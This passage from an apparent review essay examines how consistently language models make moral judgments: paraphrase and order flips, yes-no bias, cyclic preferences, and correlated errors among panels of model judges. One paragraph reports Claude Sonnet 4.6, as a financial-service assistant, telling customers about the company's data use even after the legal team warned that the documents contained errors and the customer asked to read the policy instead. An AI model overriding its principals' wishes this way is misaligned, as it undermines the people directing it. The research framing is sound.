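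Some of the spreads were far too wide to be explained by chance. In one scenario, at one level of seriousness, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of taking the action differed by 99 percentage points between paraphrases. Eight of the nine models had a spread of more than 50 points in at least one case. These figures are each model's widest spread out of fifteen, so they show the largest effect of paraphrasing rather than the typical one.

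### Trivial edits, retellings and answer formats

In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's main experiment, trivial edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, persuasive remarks 10.8% and changes of point of view 24.3%. They regard the effect of trivial edits as noise, because 7.5% falls within the 4–13% range of the models' disagreement with themselves. The figures for each model make that less convincing:

| Model | Three runs disagree | Flips after trivial edits | Flips after a change of point of view |
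|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |

The first two columns of figures also measure slightly different things. Three runs are more likely to disagree among themselves than a new run is to differ from their majority. If a model chooses between only two verdicts for each post, repetition alone would flip the verdict at between one third and two thirds of the rate in the first column. For GPT-4.1 that is at most 2.6%, so trivial edits probably change its verdict on about one post in twenty. DeepSeek V3's 8.2% could all be noise.

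The effect of point of view is well beyond noise for every model. Retelling the post in the third person flipped 27.3% of verdicts, and a first-person version without the Reddit slang flipped 21.3%. But these versions also changed the instructions and the answer labels. Labels such as "Others at fault" replaced "Not the Asshole" and its alternatives, which may account for some of the flips.

Option labels alone can change older models' answers. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) used dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed 20% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers, the smallest share for any model tested, and 53% of Llama 2 7B's.

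Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied how they asked the question, using a sample of 1,200 original and edited posts. On the unedited posts, asking for an explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions into the system message (where developers usually put standing instructions) changed 22.5%. Giving the model the post with no instructions changed 55%. Across the whole sample, a model reached the same verdict in all three formats only 35.7% of the time.

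That last figure probably makes the models look worse than they are. Without instructions, a model often offers sympathy or practical advice, and another model then has to infer a verdict. On a small validation set, this second model chose the same verdict out of five as a human rater only about half the time, though the human raters agreed with each other on just 68%. The sample also contained equal numbers of the four main verdicts, whereas more than half of the verdicts in the full collection blamed the other party, and those were the most stable. Across only the three structured formats, the four models gave the same verdict every time on 59% to 68% of the sample, so the layout of the question and random variation together still changed about a third of the verdicts or more.

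### Contradictions within one ethical stance

A combined judge often assigns a theory to each component, so its designer needs to know whether a model can keep to one theory. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested this with four dilemmas and three stances: deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. They wrote three prompts for each combination of dilemma and stance. Each prompt described the dilemma, stressed a consideration typical of the stance and asked "Is this morally correct?" Three models answered all 36 prompts. Software agents and human annotators then translated the replies into modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permitted. The researchers looked for contradictions between replies that shared a dilemma and a stance.

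The contradiction rate reached 78% for the deontological prompts about a mother with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband. That is seven pairs of replies out of nine, since each of the three models gave three replies, which make three pairs. Across all the dilemmas and stances, 19 of 108 pairs were contradictory, or about 18%. The models were also small, with 7 to about 20 billion parameters, and are far behind current systems.

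The prompts are a bigger problem than the numbers. In one, the objection is that lying to the mother violates a universal duty to tell the truth. In another, it is that telling her the truth puts a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. The question in both is then whether "this" is correct, but "this" means lying in one prompt and telling the truth in the other. A deontologist who recognises both duties could give different answers without being inconsistent. The prompts also never named the stance, so the models may not have been reasoning as deontologists.

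The translation into logic adds further doubt. In one worked example, according to a reply from Llama, whether the lie is right depends on its motives and consequences. According to another reply, it depends on weighing honesty against harm and considering the long-term effects. Nokhiz and colleagues count these as conflicting because one describes what the decision rests on and the other prescribes how to make it. Most readers would probably take both replies as the same hedge. Their example about library funding is better, because one reply makes it obligatory to share money evenly among branches and another allows that favouring the busy branches might be justified. But the two prompts had argued for opposite policies. The study gives some reason to think that small models follow whichever consideration a prompt stresses, but very little reason to expect contradictions in 78% of comparisons.

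### Steadier verdicts in newer models

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, reports much more reassuring figures for five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model judged 100 scenarios with and without a thinking mode, in which it reasons before answering. Ten of the scenarios appeared in two wordings. In either mode, every model gave the same yes-or-no verdict to both wordings in nine or all ten pairs.

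Ten pairs are too few to establish much. A model with a true flip rate of 24% on paraphrases would still give matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten pairs about a quarter of the time. All five models did that well, which makes such a high rate unlikely for these pairs, but they were all tested on the same ten, so the result may not hold for others.

Thinking did not consistently change these scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each fell from ten pairs to nine with thinking on. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva likewise found that thinking raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's full agreement across the three structured formats only from 67.8% to 69.2%. In Madur's test, thinking may have reduced a different kind of inconsistency. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its verdict with a person's nationality, race or similar traits in three of ten sets of scenarios without thinking, and in one with it.

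Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user asks four frontier models for advice. The user mentions one reason for an action and one against it, either in a single message or in successive ones. Reversing the order of the reasons changed whether the model recommended the action in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Spreading the reasons over several messages instead of one changed the recommendation in 10% to 24%. When the user stated a view, the Gemini and GPT models' ratings also shifted towards it, by up to 6.5% of the rating scale on average, but Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift.

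Tennant and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat the runs, so their flip rates include some noise. But when the reasons came in separate messages, all four models gave more weight to the later one, and noise can't explain that shared direction. A clinician who mentions the daughters' plea last might get different advice from one who mentions it first.

### Why the figures differ so much

| Study | What changed | Form of the answer | Result | Basis of the figure |
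|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | point of view | five verdicts | 24.3% flips | average over 2,939 posts and four models |
| Libert and colleagues | wording | act or don't act | 99-point spread | worst single result |
| Nokhiz and colleagues | consideration stressed | free text | 78% contradictions | nine pairs of replies |
| Madur | wording | yes or no | 0–10% flips | ten pairs per model |
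| Tennant and colleagues | order of reasons | free text, rated by a model | 13–22% flips | 200 dilemmas, four models |

Two of these figures are the highest in their studies, and the others are averages or ranges across models. The number of possible verdicts also affects the figures. In about 45% of the flips after a change of point of view, the narrator stayed guilty or stayed innocent, for example when the verdict moved from "the other party is at fault" to "no one is at fault". If van Nuenen and Sachdeva had offered only "guilty" and "innocent" as verdicts, their figure would have been about 13% instead of 24.3%.

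The choice of cases probably matters more. All five of Madur's models agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios, but on the other 21 their agreement was close to chance. A benchmark full of obvious cases will produce few flips, whatever its edits. Zhou, Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in their 2024 paper, *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models*. They swapped the positions and labels of two options and measured how often twelve models still made the same choice. After a correction for bias, average consistency was 84.8% in clear cases and 60.7% in ambiguous ones.

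Those models are several generations old, and some were hardly judging the cases. Llama 2 13B tended to choose option B in ambiguous cases, whatever B was. Such a habit can look like a moral preference. Oh and Demberg found that an earlier study of self-driving cars had distributed the options unevenly, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to favour pets over humans by three to one. Another early benchmark, *TrolleyBench*, followed its dilemmas with clarifying and contradictory questions and found middling consistency in four models.

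Newer models still show biases of this kind. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on ten frontier models and 20 dilemmas. A model with a settled view should give opposite answers when asked whether it approves of an action and whether it opposes it. With thinking off and "yes" printed as the first option, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to each question more than 90% of the time, so a test that used only one of them would have made the model appear to hold a firm moral opinion.

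Huang separates the causes by varying the question, the printed order and the labels independently. Let p₊ be the probability that a model endorses an action when "yes" means endorsement, and p₋ the probability when "no" does:

bias = p₊ − p₋

A model that always says "no" has a bias of −1, and one that answers on the merits has a bias of 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from its position. A model with a bias near 0 can still favor one verdict. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased on this measure, but with neutral labels it strongly preferred affirmative verdicts, whichever label stood for them.

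The same models were much steadier when they rated each action on a scale of net support from −1 to 1. The typical spread between equivalent questions was 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the model. Free-text answers agreed well with the ratings. So much of the instability in yes-or-no benchmarks may come from the answer format, which a designer can change.

### Changes that should alter a verdict

A low flip rate is good only if the edits are irrelevant. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, deliberately made changes that psychologists know affect people's moral judgments. They took 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good reason. One kind of edit spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with the decision-maker's family or friends. They averaged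 60 answers to each version over three question forms and both orders of the options to keep the format from skewing the results.

Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. A survey of 132 people showed similar shifts. However, people responded most to personal relationships and least to the benefits, while most models responded most to the benefits. Models whose original verdicts matched people's did not necessarily shift in the same cases as people did.

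The shift in people's verdicts is evidence that they find these details relevant, but they could be mistaken. A description of terrified screams tells the reader little that the word "hostages" did not. Ethical theories disagree about whether it should matter that the hostages are one's own family. So in the hospital assistant, an edit that turns a stranger into a daughter should affect the care component but not the outcomes component. Requiring the same low flip rate from both would make the care component worse.

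A judge that never changes its verdict is also defective. Tennant and colleagues include this in their definition of robustness, calling a model too rigid if it ignores relevant new information. In one of their conversations, a model advises a guest to expose a resort's unethical practices, and the guest replies that there is no WiFi and they are leaving in two hours. All four models generally adjusted to facts like this and ignored irrelevant remarks about the weather. Claude Opus 4.6 adjusted least. In dilemmas about what an AI agent should do, a new reason in favour of acting shifted it by only 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1, although it still responded to reasons against. Some developers might want an AI agent to be that cautious, but the test can't distinguish caution from rigidity.

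Libert and colleagues found a clearer case of stubbornness in Claude Sonnet 4.6. As an assistant for a financial service, it almost always told customers directly how the company used their data, at every level of sensitivity, which made it highly decisive. It still did so after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online instead. Libert and colleagues worry that training a model to maximise their score could encourage such rigidity, so they recommend using the score only for evaluation.

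They also test sensitivity without deciding which verdict is right. They raise the stakes in five steps and let the model change its verdict, but penalise it for changing back. The hospital assistant would fail this test if it switched back and forth as the wife's journey grew longer. The models did well, with only five of the 27 combinations of model and scenario scoring below 0.9 out of 1. However, the score uses averages over the five paraphrases, so reversals within a single wording could cancel out.

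Even a judge that ignores irrelevant changes and responds sensibly to higher stakes may be wrong. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) measures consistency and validity separately. It tests consistency by reversing the order of presentation, and validity partly by checking whether the model simply sides with the person telling the story.

### From component flips to combined verdicts

A component's flips are inputs to the combined verdict, and the same flip rate can have very different effects. Suppose three components vote between two options, and an edit flips each of them independently with the same probability. The figures for trivial edits and changes of point of view then give these results:

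| Chance that each component flips | Combined verdict flips if the vote was unanimous | Combined verdict flips if the vote was two to one |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 1.6% | 13.4% |
| 24.3% | 14.8% | 33.8% |

The panel changes its verdict less often than its components do when they start out unanimous, and more often when they start out divided. Each component is also likely to change its verdict most often in the divided cases. If an edit always flips either all the components or none, the panel's verdict changes exactly as often as theirs.

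In practice, models do not flip independently, and the evidence on how their flips combine is mixed. When at least one model in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study changed its verdict, average agreement between the models rose by 1.8 percentage points. They infer that many flips are cases of an outlier model joining the others. Flips of that kind would not change a majority verdict.

Other edits flip several models in the same direction. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models gave the verdict that no one was at fault. When an edit replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four changed their verdict to put him at fault, so a majority vote would have flipped too.

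To measure how consistent a combined judge is, its developer has to run the edited cases through the whole system, and also run the unedited case repeatedly to see how much the output varies without any edits. Recording each component's score as well as its verdict would help, since the average score can cross the threshold even when no component's verdict changes.

The scores would also show how much margin the judge needs. Across Huang's model configurations, the median spread between equivalent ways of asking for a rating was 0.14. On the assistant's scale of 0 to 10, that is about 1.4 points in one component's gap between two options. In the first example, telling the patient now beat delay by one point in total, so rephrasing one component's question could have reversed the recommendation. Averaging each component's scores over several phrasings would make a reversal less likely, but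 the assistant would have to query every component several times for each patient.

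## Tests of whether moral choices form a ranking

A test for flips needs only two versions of one case. To find a cycle, the tester needs the judge's choice on every pair from a set of options, and then checks whether any ranking fits them all. This is harder with language models because they often answer the same question differently from one run to the next. The hospital assistant might choose telling over delaying in 70% of runs, so the tester has to decide what pattern of percentages counts as a ranking.

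### Three definitions of a ranking

Wasson and colleagues use three definitions. The first, the weak utility model, supposes that the judge has one fixed ranking and sometimes departs from it. There must be a ranking such that, whenever it puts x above y,

P(x over y) ≥ 0.5

where P(x over y) is the probability that the judge chooses x from that pair. The second, the high certainty model, raises the 0.5 to 0.9. The third, the general random utility model, lets the judge have several rankings and draw one at random for each answer:

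P(x over y) = sum of the probabilities of all the rankings that put x above y

Plainer names for the three are the single-order test, the strict test and the mixture test.

The mixture test sounds the most forgiving, but a judge can fail it and pass the others. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), imagine a student, Jim, who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places, A, B and C. Another student, Bob, does the same with his own adviser. The first two rows give their choices, and the third row adds an adviser who hardly wavers:

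| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Single order | Strict | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jim's adviser | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | fails | fails | passes |
| Bob's adviser | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | passes | fails | fails |
| Third adviser | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | passes | passes | fails |

Jim's adviser picks the place nearest to where she has been teaching. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so she ranks the places A, B, C on the first day, B, C, A on the second, and C, A, B on the third. Each ranking is consistent, and she looks irrational only when Jim adds up the days and her choices form a circle. The three components that produced the Condorcet cycle had the same pattern of rankings, so an assistant that let a randomly chosen component answer each question would give these same percentages.

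No such story can explain Bob's adviser. If A is above B 90% of the time and B is above C 90% of the time, both must hold at least 80% of the time, and A is then above C as well. A figure of 70% is impossible. The general condition is

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

for every choice of three options, in every order. With up to five options, this condition is all there is to the mixture test. With more, the tester also has to check that some blend of complete rankings reproduces the percentages.

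Only the strict test requires firm preferences. A judge that decides every pair by coin toss passes the single-order test, with all the options tied, and also passes the mixture test.

### Five models and seven kinds of wrong

Wasson and colleagues applied the three tests to five models between January and April 2026. They took seven principles from moral foundations theory, a psychological account of what people moralise about. The principles were physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. Each prompt used one sentence each to describe two wrongs that violated different principles, and the model had to answer with the number of the worse one. For example, one sentence describes a boy setting traps to kill stray cats, and another describes the US ambassador joking in Britain about the stupidity of Americans.

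The sentences came in six blocks, from the most severe wrongs to the least. Each block had seven sentences, one for each principle, which made 21 pairs. Each model judged every pair in both presentation orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices per model and 60 sets in all. The researchers did not need to repeat any question, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) before writing it, and they read the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly.

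| Model | Sets passing the single-order test (of 12) | Strict test | Mixture test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All models (of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

The single-order test is demanding with seven options, so passing 36 of 60 sets is a better result than it may look. There are 2,097,152 ways to settle the 21 pairs in a set, and only 5,040 of them, or 0.24%, form a ranking. Each set contains 35 triples, and one cyclic triple is enough to fail it. The 24 failing sets contain 39 cyclic triples in total, and 15 of those sets contain just one. Cyclic triples make up about 1.9% of the 2,100 triples across all 60 sets, compared with 25% expected from choosing at random. The models' choices were usually close to a ranking, but only GPT-5.2 often followed one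 firmly.

The mixture test is also stricter than its results suggest, because the researchers could read the probabilities almost exactly and had no sampling error to allow for. In the fourth block, GPT-5.2 gave the same ranking in both presentation orders and followed it at least 90% of the time on every pair. One of those two sets of choices still failed the mixture test, as the third adviser does, though it would be odd to call that set incoherent.

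### What reversing the pairs changed

Swapping which wrong came first changed the ranking, or the list of cycles, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In eight of the 30, it changed whether the model passed the single-order test.

The figure of 26 includes both small and very large changes. GPT-5.2's two rankings for the first block differ only in whether sanctity or authority comes fifth. Gemini's two rankings for the fifth block disagree on 20 of the 21 pairs, so the model must have picked the same position both times on each of those 20. Both of these Gemini sets passed the single-order test. A bias towards one position can even create a perfect ranking. If a tester keeps the wrongs in a fixed sequence and always puts the earlier one first, a model that always answers "1" will reproduce that sequence, whatever the wrongs are. Some of the 36 passes may therefore reflect position more than moral preference.

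The result stayed the same in only four comparisons, and in two of those the model repeated a cycle. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each produced a cycle in both presentation orders among the same three sentences: a staff member interrupts the mayor's speech, a boy tells a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general vows never to buy an American product. Position is unlikely to explain a cycle that appears in both orders, so these are probably the study's best candidates for a circular moral preference.

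### A ranking that exists only on average

Researchers often pool a model's answers before looking for a pattern. Wasson and colleagues did this by averaging the 12 probabilities for each pair of principles. Every model except Llama 4 then passed both the single-order test and the mixture test. Gemini had failed the mixture test in all 12 separate sets. No model passed the strict test. The four pooled rankings were nearly identical, with physical care first and loyalty last in all of them.

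According to the paper, the pooled rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok don't match the rankings from any of those models' separate sets. Its tables support this for DeepSeek and Grok, and also for Gemini, but not for GPT-5.2, whose pooled ranking matches its ranking in the fourth set. So for three of the four models, the averages suggest a moral hierarchy that the model didn't follow in any single set.

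A small example with the hospital options (tell now, delay, conceal) shows how this can happen:

| | T over D | D over C | T over C | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | cycle |
| Set 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | cycle |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | T, D, C |

Both sets fail all three tests, but their average passes the single-order and mixture tests. Averaging pulls the probabilities towards one half, which makes the mixture test easier to pass. With three options, any probabilities between one third and two thirds will pass. Averaging sets that pass the mixture test can never produce a failure, because an average of mixtures of rankings is also a mixture of rankings. On the single-order test, however, averaging can turn passes into a failure. In an example from Wasson and colleagues, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 fit the order T, D, C, and probabilities of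 0.2, 0.9 and 0 fit D, C, T. Their averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle.

Research on people has the same problem. According to *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone's Individual Preferences*, a population can behave as though it followed a theory that none of its members follows. Collecting more data does not remove this artefact, because it is a property of the whole population.

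Wasson and colleagues call the pooled structure illusory, which may be too strong. Averaging over the two presentation orders is a standard way to cancel a bias towards one position. If a model picks T over D 90% of the time when T comes first and 30% when it comes second, 60% is a reasonable estimate of its preference. Averaging over six blocks of different wrongs is harder to defend, but the study pools both orders and blocks, so its result doesn't separate the two effects.

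The pooled rankings may also reflect how severe the wrongs were rather than a hierarchy of principles. Human volunteers had rated the sentences for severity, and the wrongs within a block were not equally severe. Averaged over the blocks, the ratings put physical care first, followed by sanctity, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority and loyalty. This order agrees with the pooled ranking of GPT-5.2 and Gemini on 18 of 21 pairs. A model that roughly tracked how bad people find each act would produce much the same order without giving any weight to principles as such.

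Combined judges often work by averaging their components' outputs. If the two sets in the table are two components, an assistant that averages their choice probabilities ranks the options T, D, C and passes the test, although neither component has a ranking. That could be a good reason to combine them, since errors in different directions cancel. But the hospital could not justify the ranking by pointing to a component that produces it, and a developer who tests only the averaged output would not learn that each component's choices form a cycle.

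### Limits of the study

The probabilities describe the first token of an answer, and all five models ran with reasoning switched off. Models sometimes reach different conclusions when they can elaborate before answering. The method also excluded Anthropic's Claude, which does not provide these probabilities. Companies have since released stronger models than the five tested.

The blocks differ in content as well as severity. In the first block, a man violates liberty by stopping his wife from leaving home or seeing other people. In the sixth, a father violates it by requiring his son to become an airline pilot. A sensible judge could rank liberty near the top in one block and near the bottom in the other, so a change of ranking between blocks is weak evidence of inconsistency. The researchers also did not check whether the models agreed with the human raters about which principle each sentence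 violates. Neither problem affects the cycles, because each set uses the same seven sentences throughout, whatever principles they violate.

### How people do on the same tests

The study adapted its design from *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (2025), in which Michel Regenwetter and four colleagues tested 28 people. Everyone's choices were consistent with both the single-order model and the mixture model, but the model that allows few errors did poorly. Most participants ranked physical care first and loyalty last, as did four of the five AI models once their answers were pooled.

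Comparing the score of 28 out of 28 with 36 or 13 out of 60 is unfair to the models. Researchers can only estimate a person's choice probabilities from repeated answers, so they have to allow for violations that could be due to chance. The test of the language models allowed almost no violations. In an earlier review, Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed 107 data sets in which groups of people had made choices of many kinds, and in 12 of them the raw percentages broke the conditions of the mixture model. Only four of the 12 violations were statistically significant, about what chance would produce. All 12 data sets would have failed by the standard applied to the language models.

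Researchers have overstated human irrationality for the same reason. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported circular preferences among eight students who chose repeatedly between gambles. Others cited the result for decades, but a reanalysis in 1985 found that only one violation was statistically significant.

### Other tests of single models

Several studies report that language models' choices are close to transitive. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 and found them generally transitive, with violations only in the versions trained for conversation. *Utility Engineering* (2025) sampled sets of three possible states of the world and found that cycles in models' preferences became rarer as models grew, falling below 1% for the largest. *When Preferences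 Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking to some of the choices that seven recent models made about religions, animals, countries and policies. The ranking correctly predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting, and the models passed the paper's transitivity checks.

These findings conflict less with the moral study than they seem to. A cycle rate of 1% is close to 1.9%, and it would still produce about one cycle for every three sets of seven options. The remaining difference could come from the subject matter, since most of these choices do not involve a conflict between moral principles.

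Some reports of circular values rest on a loose definition of circularity. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) finds intransitive patterns in nearly all the models it tested. In one example, models including GPT-4o preferred tradition to conformity with probability 0.70 and conformity to stimulation with probability 0.80, but were evenly split between tradition and stimulation. These figures pass the single-order test, because 0.50 is not below one half, and only just pass the mixture test, because 0.70 + 0.80 − 0.50 is exactly 1, the maximum allowed. They violate only a stronger condition, strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the models to prefer tradition to stimulation with probability at least 0.80, the larger of the other two probabilities.

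*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses that stronger condition more carefully. It examined an open model, gpt-oss-20b, on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a collection of choices about whom a self-driving car should spare. The violations were larger than random variation around one scale could explain, and several rankings predicted models' choices better than one. This is compatible with the poor results on the mixture test, which requires a blend of rankings to reproduce every probability exactly. A blend can fail that test and still predict choices better than any single ranking.

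Models can also be inconsistent when asked for numbers instead of choices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had models estimate how much a person would pay for various items. The difference between two such estimates should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping the items. The answers departed too far from this for any single scale of value to summarise them faithfully. Adding up scores rules out cycles, but the scores may depend on how the developer asks for them.

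### Closer options, more cycles

Companies and researchers often use language models to judge which of two chatbot answers is better. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge model's preferences among answers from three chatbots formed a cycle. When the chatbots differed clearly in quality, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were cyclic for 4.0% of the instructions. When all three were about equally good, the figure was 8.5%. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were cyclic for 21% to 23% of instructions regardless of how much the chatbots differed in quality, close to the 25% that coin tosses would give.

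The order in which the answers are shown explains many of these cycles. It affected at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three comparisons on more than 96% of the instructions. GPT-4-Turbo also produced more cycles where order mattered, but it still produced some where order made no difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that a judge facing answers of similar quality may use different criteria for different pairs, as in rock-paper-scissors. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging over both orders produced 17% to 44% fewer cycles than choosing the order at random.

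Step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles. Both judges are several generations old, so current reasoning models may behave differently. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that reasoning would have fixed the moral rankings.

Here too, the cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among the 20 chatbots over all the instructions. But when they ranked the chatbots by how often each beat a chosen reference chatbot, the order still changed with the reference, and only 20% of the chatbots kept the same place with every reference.

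If moral options behave like chatbot answers, cycles will be most common among options that are nearly equally good, which are the cases where a hospital would most want a second and third opinion.

### Ranking people for scarce help

In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) tested models on decisions closer to moral ones: which of two households should get housing help first, and which of two emergency patients a doctor should see first. They used hospital triage records and records of single adults, families and young people experiencing homelessness in St. Louis. The judges were three small models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In an earlier study of social-service triage, members of the same group had found that models could engage with the task but made inconsistent and unreliable pairwise judgments.

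The new study counts cycles with a formula from 1940. If s is the number of other cases that a given case beats, then

number of cyclic triples = number of triples − sum over all cases of s(s − 1)/2

The formula works because every triple without a cycle has exactly one case that beats the other two, and the sum counts those triples. Thirty cases make 4,060 triples, of which at most 1,120 can be cyclic. The coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the number of cyclic triples divided by that maximum, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

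A judge can produce few cycles and still have an unstable ranking. A judge that shuffled its list of households at random each morning and answered every question from that day's list would produce no cycles, but its ranking would change daily. Conversely, a judge that always gave the same circular answers would produce the same final ranking every time. Pokharel and colleagues therefore also ran each model twice, on separate random samples of the pairs, and compared the two final rankings. Llama had the fewest cycles on all four sets of records, but Qwen had the most stable rankings on all four, despite having the most cycles on three of them.

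Pokharel and colleagues also found that the share of cyclic triples stayed roughly constant as they added cases. A standard model of noisy comparisons predicts that it should shrink, because each added case lies further along the scale and a growing share of the comparisons is easy. They infer that the language models' errors don't follow the usual pattern, in which only close cases are confused. This inference is doubtful because they drew the smaller groups at random from the full set, so any judge would show the same share on average at every group size. Because of this, a developer can use a small random sample to estimate how often a judge will contradict itself over a whole waiting list.

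Adding cases made the final rankings more stable, because each case was then in more comparisons, but it did not remove the contradictions. A household in a cycle still gets a definite place in the queue, and that place depends partly on how the ranking method happens to break the cycle.

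## What happens when several models judge together

Suppose three judges vote between two options, and an irrelevant edit to the case flips each of them independently with probability 0.1. If the judges start out unanimous, the panel's verdict changes only when at least two of them flip:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If they start out two to one, the verdict can change in two ways. The dissenter stays put while at least one member of the majority flips, or all three flip:

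0.9 × (1 − 0.9²) + 0.1³ = 0.172

A unanimous panel therefore flips 2.8% of the time and a divided one 17.2%, compared with 10% for a single judge. These two rates always add up to twice the single judge's rate. So as long as judges flip less than half the time, a panel of three flips less often overall than one judge only if it is unanimous in more than half of its cases. A larger panel flips even less often when unanimous and even more often when narrowly divided. Nine such judges flip 0.09% of the time when unanimous and 29% when split five to four.

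Panels of moral judges may not often be unanimous. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen had three models assign blame in Reddit quarrels, two at a time, the two models' first verdicts matched in 53% to 66% of cases, depending on the pair. All three could therefore have agreed in at most about 53% of cases. These were the 1,000 quarrels that had most divided Reddit's commenters, and the models chose from five verdicts, so a panel with simpler cases and two options should agree more often.

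### Nine judges, about two votes

The calculation assumes that judges flip independently, which is doubtful for models that learned from much the same text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far nine models from seven developers make the same mistakes. In two of the three main tests, the models had to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and a model was wrong if it departed from their most common answer. Kohli then applied a formula from survey statistics:

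effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the first test φ was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. If the correlation stays the same, adding more judges can't raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items in that test, and its best member on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Mixing developers did not help much, since the three most correlated pairs each paired models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the panel to 1.9 effective votes. On a task closer to moral judgment, choosing the better of two chatbot answers,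 the panel had 2.0 effective votes.

Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes, so ambiguity probably doesn't explain all of the shared errors. Some of them may still be shared opinions, because many items were arguably ambiguous and a model that sides with a large minority of people counts as wrong.

In moral cases, which often have no agreed answer, a shared opinion among models can itself be a problem. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared three human examiners with 26 models on the same 15 answers to a Thai law exam. Where the marking rules left a point of interpretation open, the examiners split two to one, and none of the models adopted the minority reading. A panel of these models would probably be very consistent on that point, but only because no model supported one of the two reasonable readings.

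Changing the aggregation rule helps only to a limited extent. The standard methods of weighting judges that Kohli considered stable closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and a panel of independent judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) presents a method that models the dependence between judges directly. It beat the usual methods on three practical tasks, including detecting toxic text. If the dependence is the same whatever the right answer is, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with adjusted weights. Otherwise, the best rule also depends on which judges agree with each other.

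Choosing the most accurate rule for combining votes can produce one that nobody would want in a moral judge. In an extreme example from the paper, the judges split when the right answer is "yes" or "no" in different ways: they disagree when it is "no" and nearly all agree when it is "yes", though they are as likely to agree on "no" as on "yes". Strong agreement on either answer is therefore evidence for "yes", and the most accurate rule returns "yes" even if every judge voted "no". The rule is statistically sound, but a hospital could hardly justify concealing a diagnosis on the grounds that every judge had voted against concealing it.

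### Shared errors and separate flips

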